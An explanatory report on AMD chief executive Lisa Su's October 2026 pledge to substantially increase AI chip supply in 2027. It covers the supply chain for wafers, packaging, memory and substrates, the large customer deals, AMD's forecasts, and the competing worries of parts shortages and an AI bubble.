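# AMD's pledge to substantially increase AI chip supply in 2027

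## What Lisa Su said in Taipei and how AI chips are made

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American company that designs processors for personal computers, games consoles, servers and artificial intelligence. On 6 October 2026 its chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei that AMD had raised its supply of chips through 2026, that demand was even higher, and that supply would rise substantially in 2027. AMD owns no chip factories, and many of the companies that make and assemble its products have their headquarters in Taiwan.

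The promise covered two kinds of chip. A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its software. AMD's server CPUs are called EPYC. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as a chip for drawing images. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists largely of such calculations. An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, tailored to AI work. AMD's accelerators are called Instinct.

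AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in AI GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026), and its market value had recently passed $1 trillion. Nvidia still dominates the market, and analysts cited in TaiwanPlus' *AMD's Lisa Su Highlights Taiwan's Role in Chip Designer's Strategy* count AMD among the few companies able to challenge it. AMD once ran its own factories but spun them off in 2009. Some large technology companies are now thinking of building their own factories. When reporters asked Su about that, she said AMD would keep its "asset-light" model, in which it designs the chips and partners make them, as 吳 (2026) reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency in *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*.

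### The wording and the missing number

Su said, "we're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027". TechSpot's headline, *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026), changed "substantially" to "massively". Su also said that AMD needed more capacity and that she had come to Taipei partly to make sure its suppliers could increase production of both CPUs and GPUs.

Su had already said much of this in Taipei in May. Lee and Blanchard reported then that she expected supply to grow in every quarter of 2026, with significantly more planned for 2027 and beyond. She was talking about CPUs, a market she called "tight" after demand had exceeded everyone's forecasts from a year earlier. In October she included GPUs as well, and said that the increases promised for 2026 had happened.

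Su gave no figure for 2027 in chips, wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) or revenue. Wedelek (2026) makes the same complaint in *AMD zapowiada zwiększenie podaży chipów w 2027 roku*, published on a Polish hardware site. The omission matters because "supply" can mean at least three quantities, which need not change together: chips shipped, sales in dollars, or compute, the computing power available for AI. People in the industry measure compute in chips, in operations per second or in the electrical power that the machines draw.

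Chip shipments, computing power and sales can grow at very different rates. As an invented example, suppose AMD ships 30% more accelerators in 2027 than in 2026, and each new one does twice the work of an old one and sells for 50% more. Total operations per second would then rise by 160% (1.3 × 2 = 2.6) and sales by 95% (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95). All three increases would more or less fit the word "substantially", and a customer waiting for machines would care a good deal which one Su meant.

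Four weeks later, on its quarterly call with investors on 3 November, AMD spoke of revenue growing by more than 80% in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*. The company also said on the call that it was talking to customers about sharing the rising cost of memory. Part of the revenue growth could come from higher prices, so the number of chips may not grow at the same rate.

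### Whom she met

Su had landed in Taiwan on 5 October, according to 三立新聞網's *蘇媽傳赴韓前先來台！為搶台積電產能面會魏哲家 明將短暫公開露面*. She spent the next morning in closed meetings at a Taipei hotel. Foxconn chairman Young Liu and Asus chairman Jonney Shih came to see her there, according to 三立新聞網's *蘇姿丰快閃來台！聚焦台廠供應鏈產能 鴻海、華碩董座親赴會談* (2026). Foxconn assembles electronics, including AI servers, for other companies, while Asus sells computers and servers under its own name.

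Around midday, Su told reporters that she had also met executives of Acer, another Taiwanese computer brand, and Quanta, another large server builder, according to *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼* (吳, 2026). All four meetings had taken place by then, but her visit to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the manufacturer on which AMD depends most, was still planned for that afternoon in Hsinchu. She also told the reporters that AMD would add to the US$10 billion it had pledged in May to its Taiwanese supply chain, and she called on technology companies to cooperate on AI safety.

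Su went to South Korea next, because most of the memory comes from there. A week earlier, The Korea Times' *AMD chief to visit Korea next month* (2026) had reported that she planned to meet Samsung executives, the science minister and the heads of Korean AI chip startups around 8 October. On the 7th, she met Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, and then spent three hours and sixteen minutes, including dinner, at Samsung's offices with Jun Young-hyun, who runs its chip division, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*. She announced no contract afterwards.

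Su's hosts were server builders, a chip manufacturer and two memory makers, all of which have a role in producing an AI accelerator and putting it into use.

### Wafers

AMD's engineers decide what an accelerator's circuits should do, lay them out layer by layer, and send the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the world's largest foundry and AMD's main one.

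TSMC starts from a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Its machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive film, project one layer of the circuit onto it, and etch away or add material to match the pattern. They repeat this for dozens more layers. The whole process takes months. The finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies. An advanced wafer is made with the newest manufacturing technology and has the smallest circuit features. TSMC calls its newest generation "2-nanometre", which is more a label than a measurement. AMD began raising production of its next server CPUs with this technology in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD unveils US$10 billion Taiwan AI investment* (2026).

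The yield is the share of dies that pass their tests. The number of usable dies is the number of wafers, times the dies on each wafer, times the yield. AMD can get more chips from the same wafers if yields improve or it designs smaller dies. Beyond that, it needs more wafers, which TSMC can provide only by taking them from another customer or by expanding its factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

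In a hypothetical year that illustrates how the later steps affect this one, TSMC makes AMD enough good dies for 150,000 accelerators.

### Packaging and memory

A bare die is unusable until packaging gives it power, protection and connections to the rest of the machine. Packaging an ordinary processor is fairly simple. A leading AI accelerator is harder to package because it contains more silicon than a lithography machine can print as one piece, so its designers split it into several dies that must work as one. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon, including memory, into one working part.

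Most leading accelerators use TSMC's packaging method, called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the processor dies and the memory side by side on a thin base layer with extremely fine wiring, so signals travel a few millimetres instead of crossing a circuit board. Other firms also package chips, and some are developing fan-out panel-level packaging (FOPLP), which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. A rectangular panel wastes less space at the edges and holds more chips at a time.

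TSMC currently does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and Nvidia has secured around 60% of that capacity, according to estimates by Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site. If those figures are roughly right, AMD has to share the remaining 40% with every other customer, however many wafers it gets. If AMD had dies for 150,000 accelerators in a year but packaging for only 120,000, it would have to store the dies for the other 30,000. AMD would already have paid for those dies, and they would lose value as newer designs came out.

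The memory has its own supply chain. DRAM, the working memory in PCs, phones and servers, holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. An accelerator can calculate far faster than ordinary DRAM can supply data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around this by stacking DRAM dies, connecting them vertically, and placing the stack right beside the processor, where thousands of wires can carry data in parallel. AMD and SK Hynix developed the first generation together, and AMD began selling it in a graphics card in 2015.

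The current generation is HBM4. According to *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"* (권, 2026), Su said in Seoul that AMD had begun shipping its newest accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, with HBM4, and that Samsung and SK Hynix were both supporting it well. The third large HBM maker is Micron, an American company.

Each accelerator needs several stacks of HBM, so every additional accelerator adds several stacks to demand. If every accelerator in the imaginary year needs eight stacks and the memory makers deliver 800,000, AMD can finish 100,000 accelerators, with both dies and packaging capacity left over. One bad stack can spoil an expensive package, because the memory is placed next to dies that have already been through months of processing.

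Buyers protect themselves by committing early. Under a long-term agreement, a customer reserves part of a supplier's output for a year or more ahead. AMD told investors in November that it had such agreements with some of its memory suppliers. With a capacity prepayment, the customer also pays in advance to fund new production, in return for a share of the output.

### Substrates

The package still has to be connected to a circuit board, whose contacts are much larger and farther apart than the microscopic ones under the silicon. A substrate, which is a small, dense board of alternating copper and insulating layers, spreads the connections out and carries power up to the chip. Specialist companies, many of them in Taiwan and Japan, make substrates. A substrate costs far less than the silicon on top of it, but no accelerator can ship without one. Larger packages need larger substrates with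 more layers, so the same factory produces fewer of them.

When Su described the ramp on 6 October, she named substrate makers among the suppliers, along with TSMC and the companies that package and test chips. In November AMD listed wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory as what it was securing for 2027. AMD can finish only as many accelerators as the most limited of these inputs allows. In the imaginary year that number is 100,000, and it would still be 100,000 if AMD bought 50% more wafers.

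The inputs also have to arrive at about the same time, although their suppliers need very different amounts of notice. Su, who called semiconductors a "team sport" in Seoul, said AMD now plans three to five years ahead with its partners, instead of one or two, so that all the capacity comes in together.

### Racks and power

A finished accelerator goes to a server builder such as Foxconn or Quanta. AI servers are mounted in tall metal cabinets called racks, and AMD now designs whole racks as well as chips. Its rack-scale system, Helios, joins many MI455X accelerators so they can work on one model together. Su said in Taipei that Helios had been shipping since the third quarter, on schedule, and that volumes would keep growing over the following quarters.

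Besides accelerators, a rack needs CPUs to prepare data and hand out the work, ordinary DRAM for those CPUs, network equipment to link everything, and power and cooling gear. A server builder who has the accelerators but lacks the EPYC processors to go with them cannot deliver a working rack, so a promise about GPUs alone would have been less useful to AMD's customers. Su had said earlier in the year that inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, had put CPUs at the centre of demand, and that nobody had been talking about a CPU shortage six or twelve months before.

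AMD does not control the last step, in which a cloud company, or an AI developer with its own site, installs the racks in a data centre. The data centre needs a building, a cooling system and an electricity connection, and the connection can take years to arrange. Suppose that each accelerator, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts. In the imaginary year, AMD's customers have 160 megawatts ready, enough for 80,000 of the 100,000 accelerators that AMD has finished. The other 20,000 sit in a warehouse. AMD has still shipped them and booked the sales, so it could keep a promise to increase supply in a year when the computing power in use grew by much less.

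## AMD's case for a large supply increase in 2027

AMD argues that a large supply increase in 2027 would continue growth that is already under way. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to take gigawatts of accelerators, the products they want have begun shipping, and supply has grown during 2026. Su made this case in most detail on the investor call of 3 November, the day AMD published its results for July to September.

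### Sales and forecasts

AMD's data-centre division sells Instinct accelerators, EPYC server CPUs and systems that combine them. Its third-quarter revenue was $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier and 27% from the previous quarter, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Revenue for the whole company grew by 45% to $13.4 billion, held back by an 8% fall in sales of chips for PCs and games consoles.

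AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. At that level, it would outsell Intel, its once far larger rival, for the first time (Dina, *AMD earnings*, 2026). AMD also expects accelerators to bring in more revenue than server CPUs that quarter, according to an abridged Chinese record of the investor call (Eastmoney, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026).

Alongside the growth of more than 80% in total revenue, AMD expects server CPU revenue to double in 2027 and data-centre products to make up over 80% of sales. Three months earlier, in August, it had expected server CPU revenue to grow by a little over 70%. Su told investors that the forecast had changed because customers had enlarged their plans and AMD had obtained more supply. The new forecast implies about 18% more server CPU revenue in 2027 than the old one (200 ÷ 170 = 1.18). Higher prices could explain part of the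 increase, but it is the clearest sign in AMD's forecasts that its suppliers had found some extra capacity.

AMD did not convert its 2027 percentages into dollars, but a rough estimate is possible. Its results so far and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $52 billion in revenue for 2026. Growth of 80% would take that to about $94 billion, of which at least $75 billion would come from data centres. If AMD's other businesses bring in $4.8 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, as they did in the third, the data-centre division would account for about $12.2 billion of the $17 billion forecast, or $49 billion at a yearly rate. To reach $75 billion, its 2027 sales would have to average roughly 50% above that rate. That is still a large increase, but a good deal smaller than the year-on-year figures suggest, because much of the growth will have happened before 2027 begins.

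The move from selling chips to selling whole racks also affects these figures. If AMD sells more of the parts in each rack, its revenue per accelerator rises even if it doesn't sell more accelerators.

### Inventory and purchase commitments

AMD held $11.5 billion of finished and half-finished goods at the end of the third quarter, which Eastmoney says was mostly to prepare for data-centre sales. AMD expects a gross margin of about 55% in the fourth quarter, which puts the cost of the products it sells near $7.7 billion. At that pace, the inventory would cover about four and a half months of sales. That looks reasonable for a company whose wafers take months to make and whose sales are growing this fast, but it would look much less so if orders stalled.

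Purchase commitments are contracts that oblige AMD to pay for goods even if it no longer wants them. They rose from $4.3 billion in September 2024 to $12.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to *AMD 10-K filed February 4, 2026 (FY25)*, an online digest of AMD's annual report. They then more than doubled in three months, reaching $25.66 billion by the end of the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenCapital's *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation*, a page of data drawn from company accounts.

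These contracts are better evidence of what AMD's managers believe than anything Su told reporters, because AMD loses money if the managers are wrong. They are much weaker evidence of what the suppliers can do. The totals do not separate wafers from memory, or deliveries in 2027 from earlier and later ones, and $8.5 billion of the $12.2 billion outstanding at the end of 2025 was due within 2026. The preparations also use up cash. S&P Global (2026) remarked in August that the gap between AMD's growing profits and the cash it generates was becoming more important.

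### What the large customers have agreed to buy

AMD and its largest customers measure their deals in gigawatts of power. At the two kilowatts per accelerator assumed in the imaginary year above, one gigawatt would run about half a million accelerators.

OpenAI signed the first of AMD's very large agreements in October 2025. AMD (2025) gave the terms of that agreement, and of a smaller deal with Oracle, alongside its results that autumn. Meta followed in February 2026, and AMD described the first deliveries in a filing the next month. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) gives the terms for Anthropic.

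| Customer | Total announced | First deliveries | What the customer gets from AMD besides chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026 | Right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026 | Right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027 | Investment of up to $5 billion |
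| Oracle | 50,000 accelerators to begin with | From the third quarter of 2026 | |

AMD's deals with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic add up to 14 gigawatts. The announced date in each deal applies to the first gigawatt, so those three gigawatts are the closest to firm orders, and the other 11 are closer to options or targets. The OpenAI and Meta agreements run over several generations of chips, some of which AMD has not finished designing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes the Anthropic deal as "up to" two gigawatts, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

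An analyst on the November call estimated that AMD deployments planned for 2027 total roughly 3 gigawatts, and asked whether customers would have the money and land for them. AMD has not issued that figure as a forecast. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports Su's reply that AMD had planned the ramp with its customers and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. If 3 gigawatts a year is about right, the 14 gigawatts announced would take almost five years to deliver. It is disputed whether the buyers can pay for all of it.

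### Shares for customers

The right to buy shares comes as a warrant, which lets its holder buy stock from AMD at a fixed price. That price is one cent a share, so the stock is nearly free, but OpenAI and Meta have to buy accelerators to earn the warrants.

Meta's warrant vests, or becomes usable, in stages, according to AMD's filing as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a financial information service. The first stage vests when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of accelerators to Meta, and the whole warrant vests only if Meta buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, the last of which is $600, and Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can acquire the shares. OpenAI's warrant works similarly.

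AMD's shares traded at about $250 in November 2025, according to Associated Press' *Advanced Micro* (2025). At that price, 160 million shares were worth $40 billion, and at $600 they would be worth $96 billion. AMD told investors in 2025 that the OpenAI agreement could bring in well over $100 billion over the next few years, according to VectorShift, which publishes material from company calls. So if all 160 million shares vest and hold their value, AMD's shareholders will in effect have returned a large part of the purchase price to OpenAI.

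The warrants' price thresholds may no longer be much of a barrier. AMD passed a market value of $1 trillion around the time of Su's trip, or about $613 a share based on the 1.63 billion shares outstanding in June. The two warrants together cover 320 million shares, about a fifth of those outstanding. Blackwood reports that AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of its customer warrants in the third quarter, a non-cash accounting entry.

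The warrants make OpenAI and Meta more likely to complete their planned purchases, since the companies receive nothing for a gigawatt they announce but never buy. But the warrants also make the agreements weaker evidence that customers would choose AMD's accelerators at full price. Anthropic's agreement is weaker evidence for a similar reason, since Anthropic may spend some of AMD's investment on AMD's chips.

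### What AMD has delivered

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. By the time of the call, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had all switched on their first Helios racks, and Su said they were running their latest models on them. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can test a rack by running its newest model on it.

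Su did not say how many racks or megawatts AMD had shipped. "First racks" suggests a small part of a gigawatt, and could mean only a few dozen machines. Outsiders will get a better measure when the warrants start to vest, because Meta's first stage requires AMD to have shipped a full gigawatt.

### The products

Most of the accelerators in the 2027 increase will be from the MI450 series. The series includes the MI455X, which is designed for large AI racks, and the MI430X, which is better at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations. LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer that should start up in the second half of 2027, will use the MI430X. The older MI350 series remains in use, and Anthropic was already running models on one of its chips, the MI355X, when it signed its agreement with AMD.

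Each Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and the latest EPYC CPUs. AMD said in November 2025 that Helios would arrive in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), Helios was in full production in July and due to ship by the end of that quarter, and OpenAI planned to speed up its use of the racks through 2027. Shipments began on time, and AMD expects them to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as four large server makers, HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, start selling Helios systems too. This affects supply as well as sales because more companies will be assembling racks at once.

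AMD's newest server CPU is Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC. AMD shipped the first Venice chips for revenue in the third quarter. Server makers expect to have systems ready in the fourth, and cloud companies plan to rent out Venice-based machines from early 2027. Su told investors that early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. She cited manufacturers' commitments to more than 240 server designs, 20% more than for the previous generation, Turin. But committing to a design costs a manufacturer much less than ordering chips, and one design may sell a hundred times as many units as another.

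AMD has also had to show that customers can start using its accelerators without long delays. Many developers wrote their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it takes work. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's software, reached version 10 in the autumn, with changes meant to start large clusters faster and keep long jobs running. To show how much easier switching had become, Su told investors that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, had got Anthropic's newest model working on MI355X racks over a weekend. This is a single example from the seller, and getting a model to run is easier than serving it cheaply to millions of users. Still, a large buyer that can switch in days has less reason to leave AMD's chips unused.

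AMD plans to launch its next accelerator, the MI500, in 2027. AMD says several leading AI developers are already discussing deployments of more than a gigawatt. But new chips usually start in small volumes, and Su told investors that production of Venice, the MI450 series and Helios was still at an early stage. These three will therefore probably account for most of the growth in 2027.

### Why AI agents need more CPUs

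An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, using other software as it goes. A chatbot that answers a question mostly needs a GPU, because the CPU only has to receive the question, pass it to the model and send back the text.

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, a model running on GPUs reads the code and writes a change, a CPU runs the program's tests, and the model reads the results and tries again. If the agent needs ten rounds, each with 20 seconds of GPU work and 60 seconds of tests, the GPUs are busy for a little over three minutes and the CPUs for ten. A single chat answer might use the same GPUs for 20 seconds and the CPU hardly at all, so the shift from chat to agents has raised demand for both, and for CPUs by more.

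Doubling the speed of the GPUs in the example would only cut each round from 80 seconds to 70, because the tests would run no faster. A customer who wants to finish more tasks also has to add CPUs, at least until the software makes better use of the existing ones. Agents also tend to need separate spaces on a server, so that one user's agent cannot damage another's files. Each space uses memory, and often processor time, for as long as the agent is working.

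Su called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". As a measure of demand, she told investors that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's personal agent, Muse, in its first six weeks. AMD has designed a rack for agents, Helion, which can hold up to 144 Venice processors and no GPUs, although customers can also order it with Instinct accelerators. The first Helion systems were due to ship in the fourth quarter.

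Agents account for only part of the growth in AMD's CPU sales. Revenue from both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter, and AMD said agents had contributed significantly but did not say how much. AMD also took business from competitors, which raises its sales even if the world buys no more CPUs. Some EPYC chips go into machines with other companies' accelerators. OpenAI, for example, chose Turin as the host CPU for its first custom-designed AI chips. Such sales benefit AMD, but they use CPUs that Helios racks also need.

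### How AMD has done against earlier targets

AMD's recent revenue forecasts have been reliable and slightly low. For the last quarter of 2025, it predicted $9.3 billion to $9.9 billion and reported $10.3 billion (AMD, 2026). The forecast had excluded sales in China, which brought in about $390 million. Without them, revenue was about $9.9 billion, the top of the range. For the second quarter of 2026, AMD forecast $11.2 billion, plus or minus $300 million (AMD, 2026), and reported $11.5 billion (AMD, 2026). For the third quarter, it forecast $13 billion with the same margin, and the result was $13.4 billion, just above the range.

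But these are easy tests. Chips take months to make, so when AMD issues a forecast for the next three months, most of what it will sell is already in a factory or a warehouse. Companies also like to set forecasts they can beat.

Targets set further ahead are more informative, and AMD has done well on those too. Its earlier goal was for revenue to grow by more than 35% in 2026, and growth will be about 51% if the fourth quarter goes as forecast. In August it expected server revenue to grow by more than 80% in the second half of the year, and in the third quarter it grew by over 100%. Lee and Blanchard reported in May that Su expected supply to rise in every quarter of 2026. She has since said that quarter-on-quarter growth in data-centre revenue sped up during the year, as one would expect if supply was rising.

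The target closest to the present pledge dates from November 2025, when AMD said its data-centre AI business would bring in tens of billions of dollars a year by 2027, according to a summary by AllMind AI. On the rough estimate above, the data-centre division will sell about $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, more than half of it from AI products. AI sales would then be running at a yearly rate of at least $24 billion, so AMD would enter 2027 at the lower end of its target range.

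AMD has no record of delivering accelerators on the scale it now describes. For OpenAI and Meta, it promised only that deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2026, and deploying a single rack would meet that promise. Helios arrived on schedule, but volume shipments had begun only a few months before Su gave her forecast, and problems with a new rack may not appear until customers run thousands of them. Anthropic's first gigawatt will be a harder test, because the agreement calls for all of it to arrive in the first half of 2027.

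## Doubts about supply and doubts about demand

AMD's forecast for 2027 depends on its suppliers delivering enough parts and its customers continuing to buy. Some sceptics expect the parts to run short and others expect demand to fade, but AMD can't have a shortage and a glut at the same time. In a shortage, AMD would sell every accelerator it finished and customers would wait for more, whereas a glut would leave it with parts it had paid for but couldn't turn into sales.

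### The case that parts will run short

According to 张, in *AMD的AI野心，卡在了产能上*, the British bank HSBC rated AMD's shares a "hold" in August 2026, just after AMD forecast that its data-centre revenue would more than double in 2027. HSBC argued that supply, more than anything else, would decide whether the shares rose or fell, and told investors to watch advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and substrates.

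HSBC calculated that AMD's target for server CPUs would require 35% more of one type of CoWoS capacity than the bank's base case allowed for. AMD has since raised that target, so on HSBC's reasoning it needs even more capacity.

AMD had paid for packaging machines and placed them at SPIL and PTI, two Taiwanese packaging firms that HSBC considers second-tier. HSBC took this as a sign that first-tier packagers, especially TSMC, had almost no room to produce more than planned before 2027. The bank also warned that low yields at the smaller firms could cut output.

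All this matters because the scarcest input sets the limit, as in the imaginary year above. Let W, P, M and S stand for the number of accelerators that AMD's wafers, packaging, memory and substrates would each allow if everything else were plentiful. Then:

Output = the smallest of W, P, M and S

In the invented example below, AMD starts with enough of each input for 100,000 accelerators. The next year it doubles its supply of three inputs but can increase its memory supply by only 20%.

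| Input | Accelerators it allows, year one | Accelerators it allows, year two | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| Packaging | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| Substrates | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| Memory | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |
| Finished accelerators | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

AMD's output rises by 20%, and it has three of the four inputs for another 80,000 accelerators that it cannot finish. The four increases average 80%, so a list of large supply deals can be badly misleading. The company selling the scarce part can also charge a great deal for it, because an extra set of memory stacks gives AMD one more accelerator to sell and an extra wafer doesn't.

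If AMD had begun with enough memory for 150,000 accelerators, the same 20% increase would have allowed 180,000, and output would have risen by 80%. To estimate output growth, outsiders therefore need to know how much slack AMD has in each input and how fast each is growing, and AMD publishes neither.

AMD can adjust a little when HBM is short. Its EPYC server CPUs don't use HBM, so it could use more of its wafers and packaging for them. It can also draw on stock or sell a version of an accelerator with less memory. But these changes mostly alter what AMD sells and don't give OpenAI the accelerators it ordered.

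AMD accepts much of this, and the dispute is over how much growth supply will allow. Eastmoney's summary of the November investor call describes the supply of parts as the limit on growth. A month before the call, Su told reporters in Taipei that the whole industry needed more packaging capacity, 吳 reported.

There is some evidence against HSBC's scepticism. Extra supply helped AMD raise its forecasts in November, and the new forecast implies 2027 revenue roughly $10 billion above the $84 billion that JPMorgan, another sceptical bank, had expected. At a UBS investor conference around the start of December, AMD said that its supply of memory, substrates and packaging supported the 2027 forecast, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026).

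AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, was less optimistic about the industry as a whole at the same conference. He said it was short of memory and that some suppliers expected the shortage to last through 2030. Antonio Neri, chief executive of the server maker HPE, has said some memory parts take more than 40 weeks to arrive. HPE sells Helios racks, so its shortages can delay AMD's customers even if AMD has all the memory it needs. But a company with good contracts can grow quickly in a shortage, so AMD's confidence and Papermaster's warning may both be justified.

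JPMorgan worried most about execution. Helios is AMD's first product sold as a complete rack, and the bank thought the risk of problems in mass production would remain significant throughout 2027. Such problems would hold back shipments even if every part arrived on time.

### Whether AMD takes parts from its rivals

If a supplier's output is fixed, every wafer or memory stack that AMD secures is one that Nvidia or another competitor loses. AMD could then keep its pledge while adding little to the world's total computing power, apart from any difference in how well the companies' chips use the same parts.

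The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. The bank also expects TSMC's total capacity to rise, so Nvidia could get more capacity even with a smaller share.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that TSMC can package a million accelerators in the first year, with 60% going to Nvidia and 10% to AMD. In the second year it can package 1.4 million, with 55% going to Nvidia and 15% to AMD. Nvidia's allocation rises from 600,000 to 770,000 and AMD's from 100,000 to 210,000. If the total had stayed at a million, AMD's extra five percentage points would have given it 50,000 more accelerators, and other customers would have lost that capacity.

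AMD replies that its commitments create new capacity. A supplier that spends billions on a factory risks having no buyers when it opens, and a customer that commits early, or pays for the machines itself, takes on part of that risk. 张 reports that AMD's capital spending rose from $389 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $808 million in the second, and that managers said the increase was for CoWoS machines at outside packaging firms. AMD wanted the machines for its Venice CPUs.

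The reply is fairly convincing for packaging, because a packaging firm with a suitable building can install new machines much faster than TSMC can build a factory. It is weaker for wafers and memory in 2027. A factory that TSMC begins because of AMD's commitments in late 2026 will not make chips for AMD within a year, so most of the extra wafers in 2027 must come from expansions already under way, and other customers want those wafers too. Memory makers can move faster by converting lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but then buyers of PCs and phones bear some of the cost.

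### The case that demand will not last

In a financial bubble, investors pay for growth that later earnings do not justify, and spending falls sharply when they stop. People who think AI is in a bubble doubt that AMD's customers will be able to afford all the accelerators they have said they will buy.

Sara Awad, an analyst at the research firm Tech Contrarians, argued in August that the AI bubble was real and still growing. She saw a widening gap between investment in AI infrastructure and the returns on it (金融界, 2026, *分析师拉响警报*). She put capital spending on AI at more than $740 billion and pointed out that Google and Amazon had begun to spend more cash than their businesses generated.

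Awad also mentioned that Meta had discussed renting out computing capacity it might not need. That should worry AMD more than anything else on her list, since Meta is one of its largest customers and a company with spare capacity has less reason to hurry its next delivery. But renting out capacity is cloud companies' normal business, and if Meta finds renters easily, that is evidence of demand from others.

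Awad also worries about falling prices. She cited figures from the bank Jefferies for the average price of running AI models per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The price ranged from $1.45 to $2.04 between late May and mid-July, then fell to about $1.17 in August, partly because of competition from Chinese models.

Demand for chips depends on the number of tokens used and the computing each one takes, so it can grow while token prices fall. If the price drops by 40%, customers have to use two-thirds more tokens to keep sellers' revenue level (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). If they use three times as many, revenue rises by 80%. Sellers can also lose money while their machines are full, but they could not keep buying accelerators that way for long.

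By November the warnings were blunter. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, declared that the AI gold rush "as we knew it" was over. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about AI companies' finances, published *The NVIDIA Bubble* (2026) the same week. He considers generative AI's effect on the world economy dubious. In SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), analysts at theCUBE Research had already tried to forecast when AI scarcity would turn into a surplus.

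### Chip suppliers that finance their customers

Much of the argument concerns circular deals, in which a chip supplier funds the companies that buy its chips. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to fill data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. Smith (2025) noted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article on fears of an AI bust mentioned such deals.

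The sums had grown by the summer of 2026. According to Awad, Nvidia had considered about $250 billion in financial support for OpenAI. It was also working with six large Wall Street banks to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for its customers to build AI infrastructure. Awad expected the financing to end the boom, as companies ran out of their own cash and relied more on credit. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compared Nvidia's customer financing to a Jenga tower and asked what would happen if it collapsed.

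For example, a chip company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that then spends the money on the company's chips. The chip company would report $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two firms had paid for anything yet. If the public later paid for the developer's services, the investment would be sound, like a car maker's loan to a driver who keeps up the payments. If not, the chip company would lose both its investment and its customer.

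This has happened before. Around 2000, Lucent and Nortel, which made equipment for telephone and internet networks, lent large sums to young telecoms companies to buy it. Many of those customers went bankrupt in the crash that followed, leaving loans unpaid and a lot of nearly new equipment on the market.

AMD supports its own customers by investing in Anthropic and issuing warrants to OpenAI and Meta. The warrants cost AMD no cash, so they are safer for AMD than a loan, but they work best when its share price is high. If investors lost faith in AI, the shares would be worth less to OpenAI just as it became harder for OpenAI to raise money elsewhere, and the remaining price thresholds would be harder to reach. The warrants would therefore be a weaker incentive when AMD most needed one.

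### What business users have gained

Companies that pay for AI will presumably want a return eventually, and the measured returns have been modest. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, only 39% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI.

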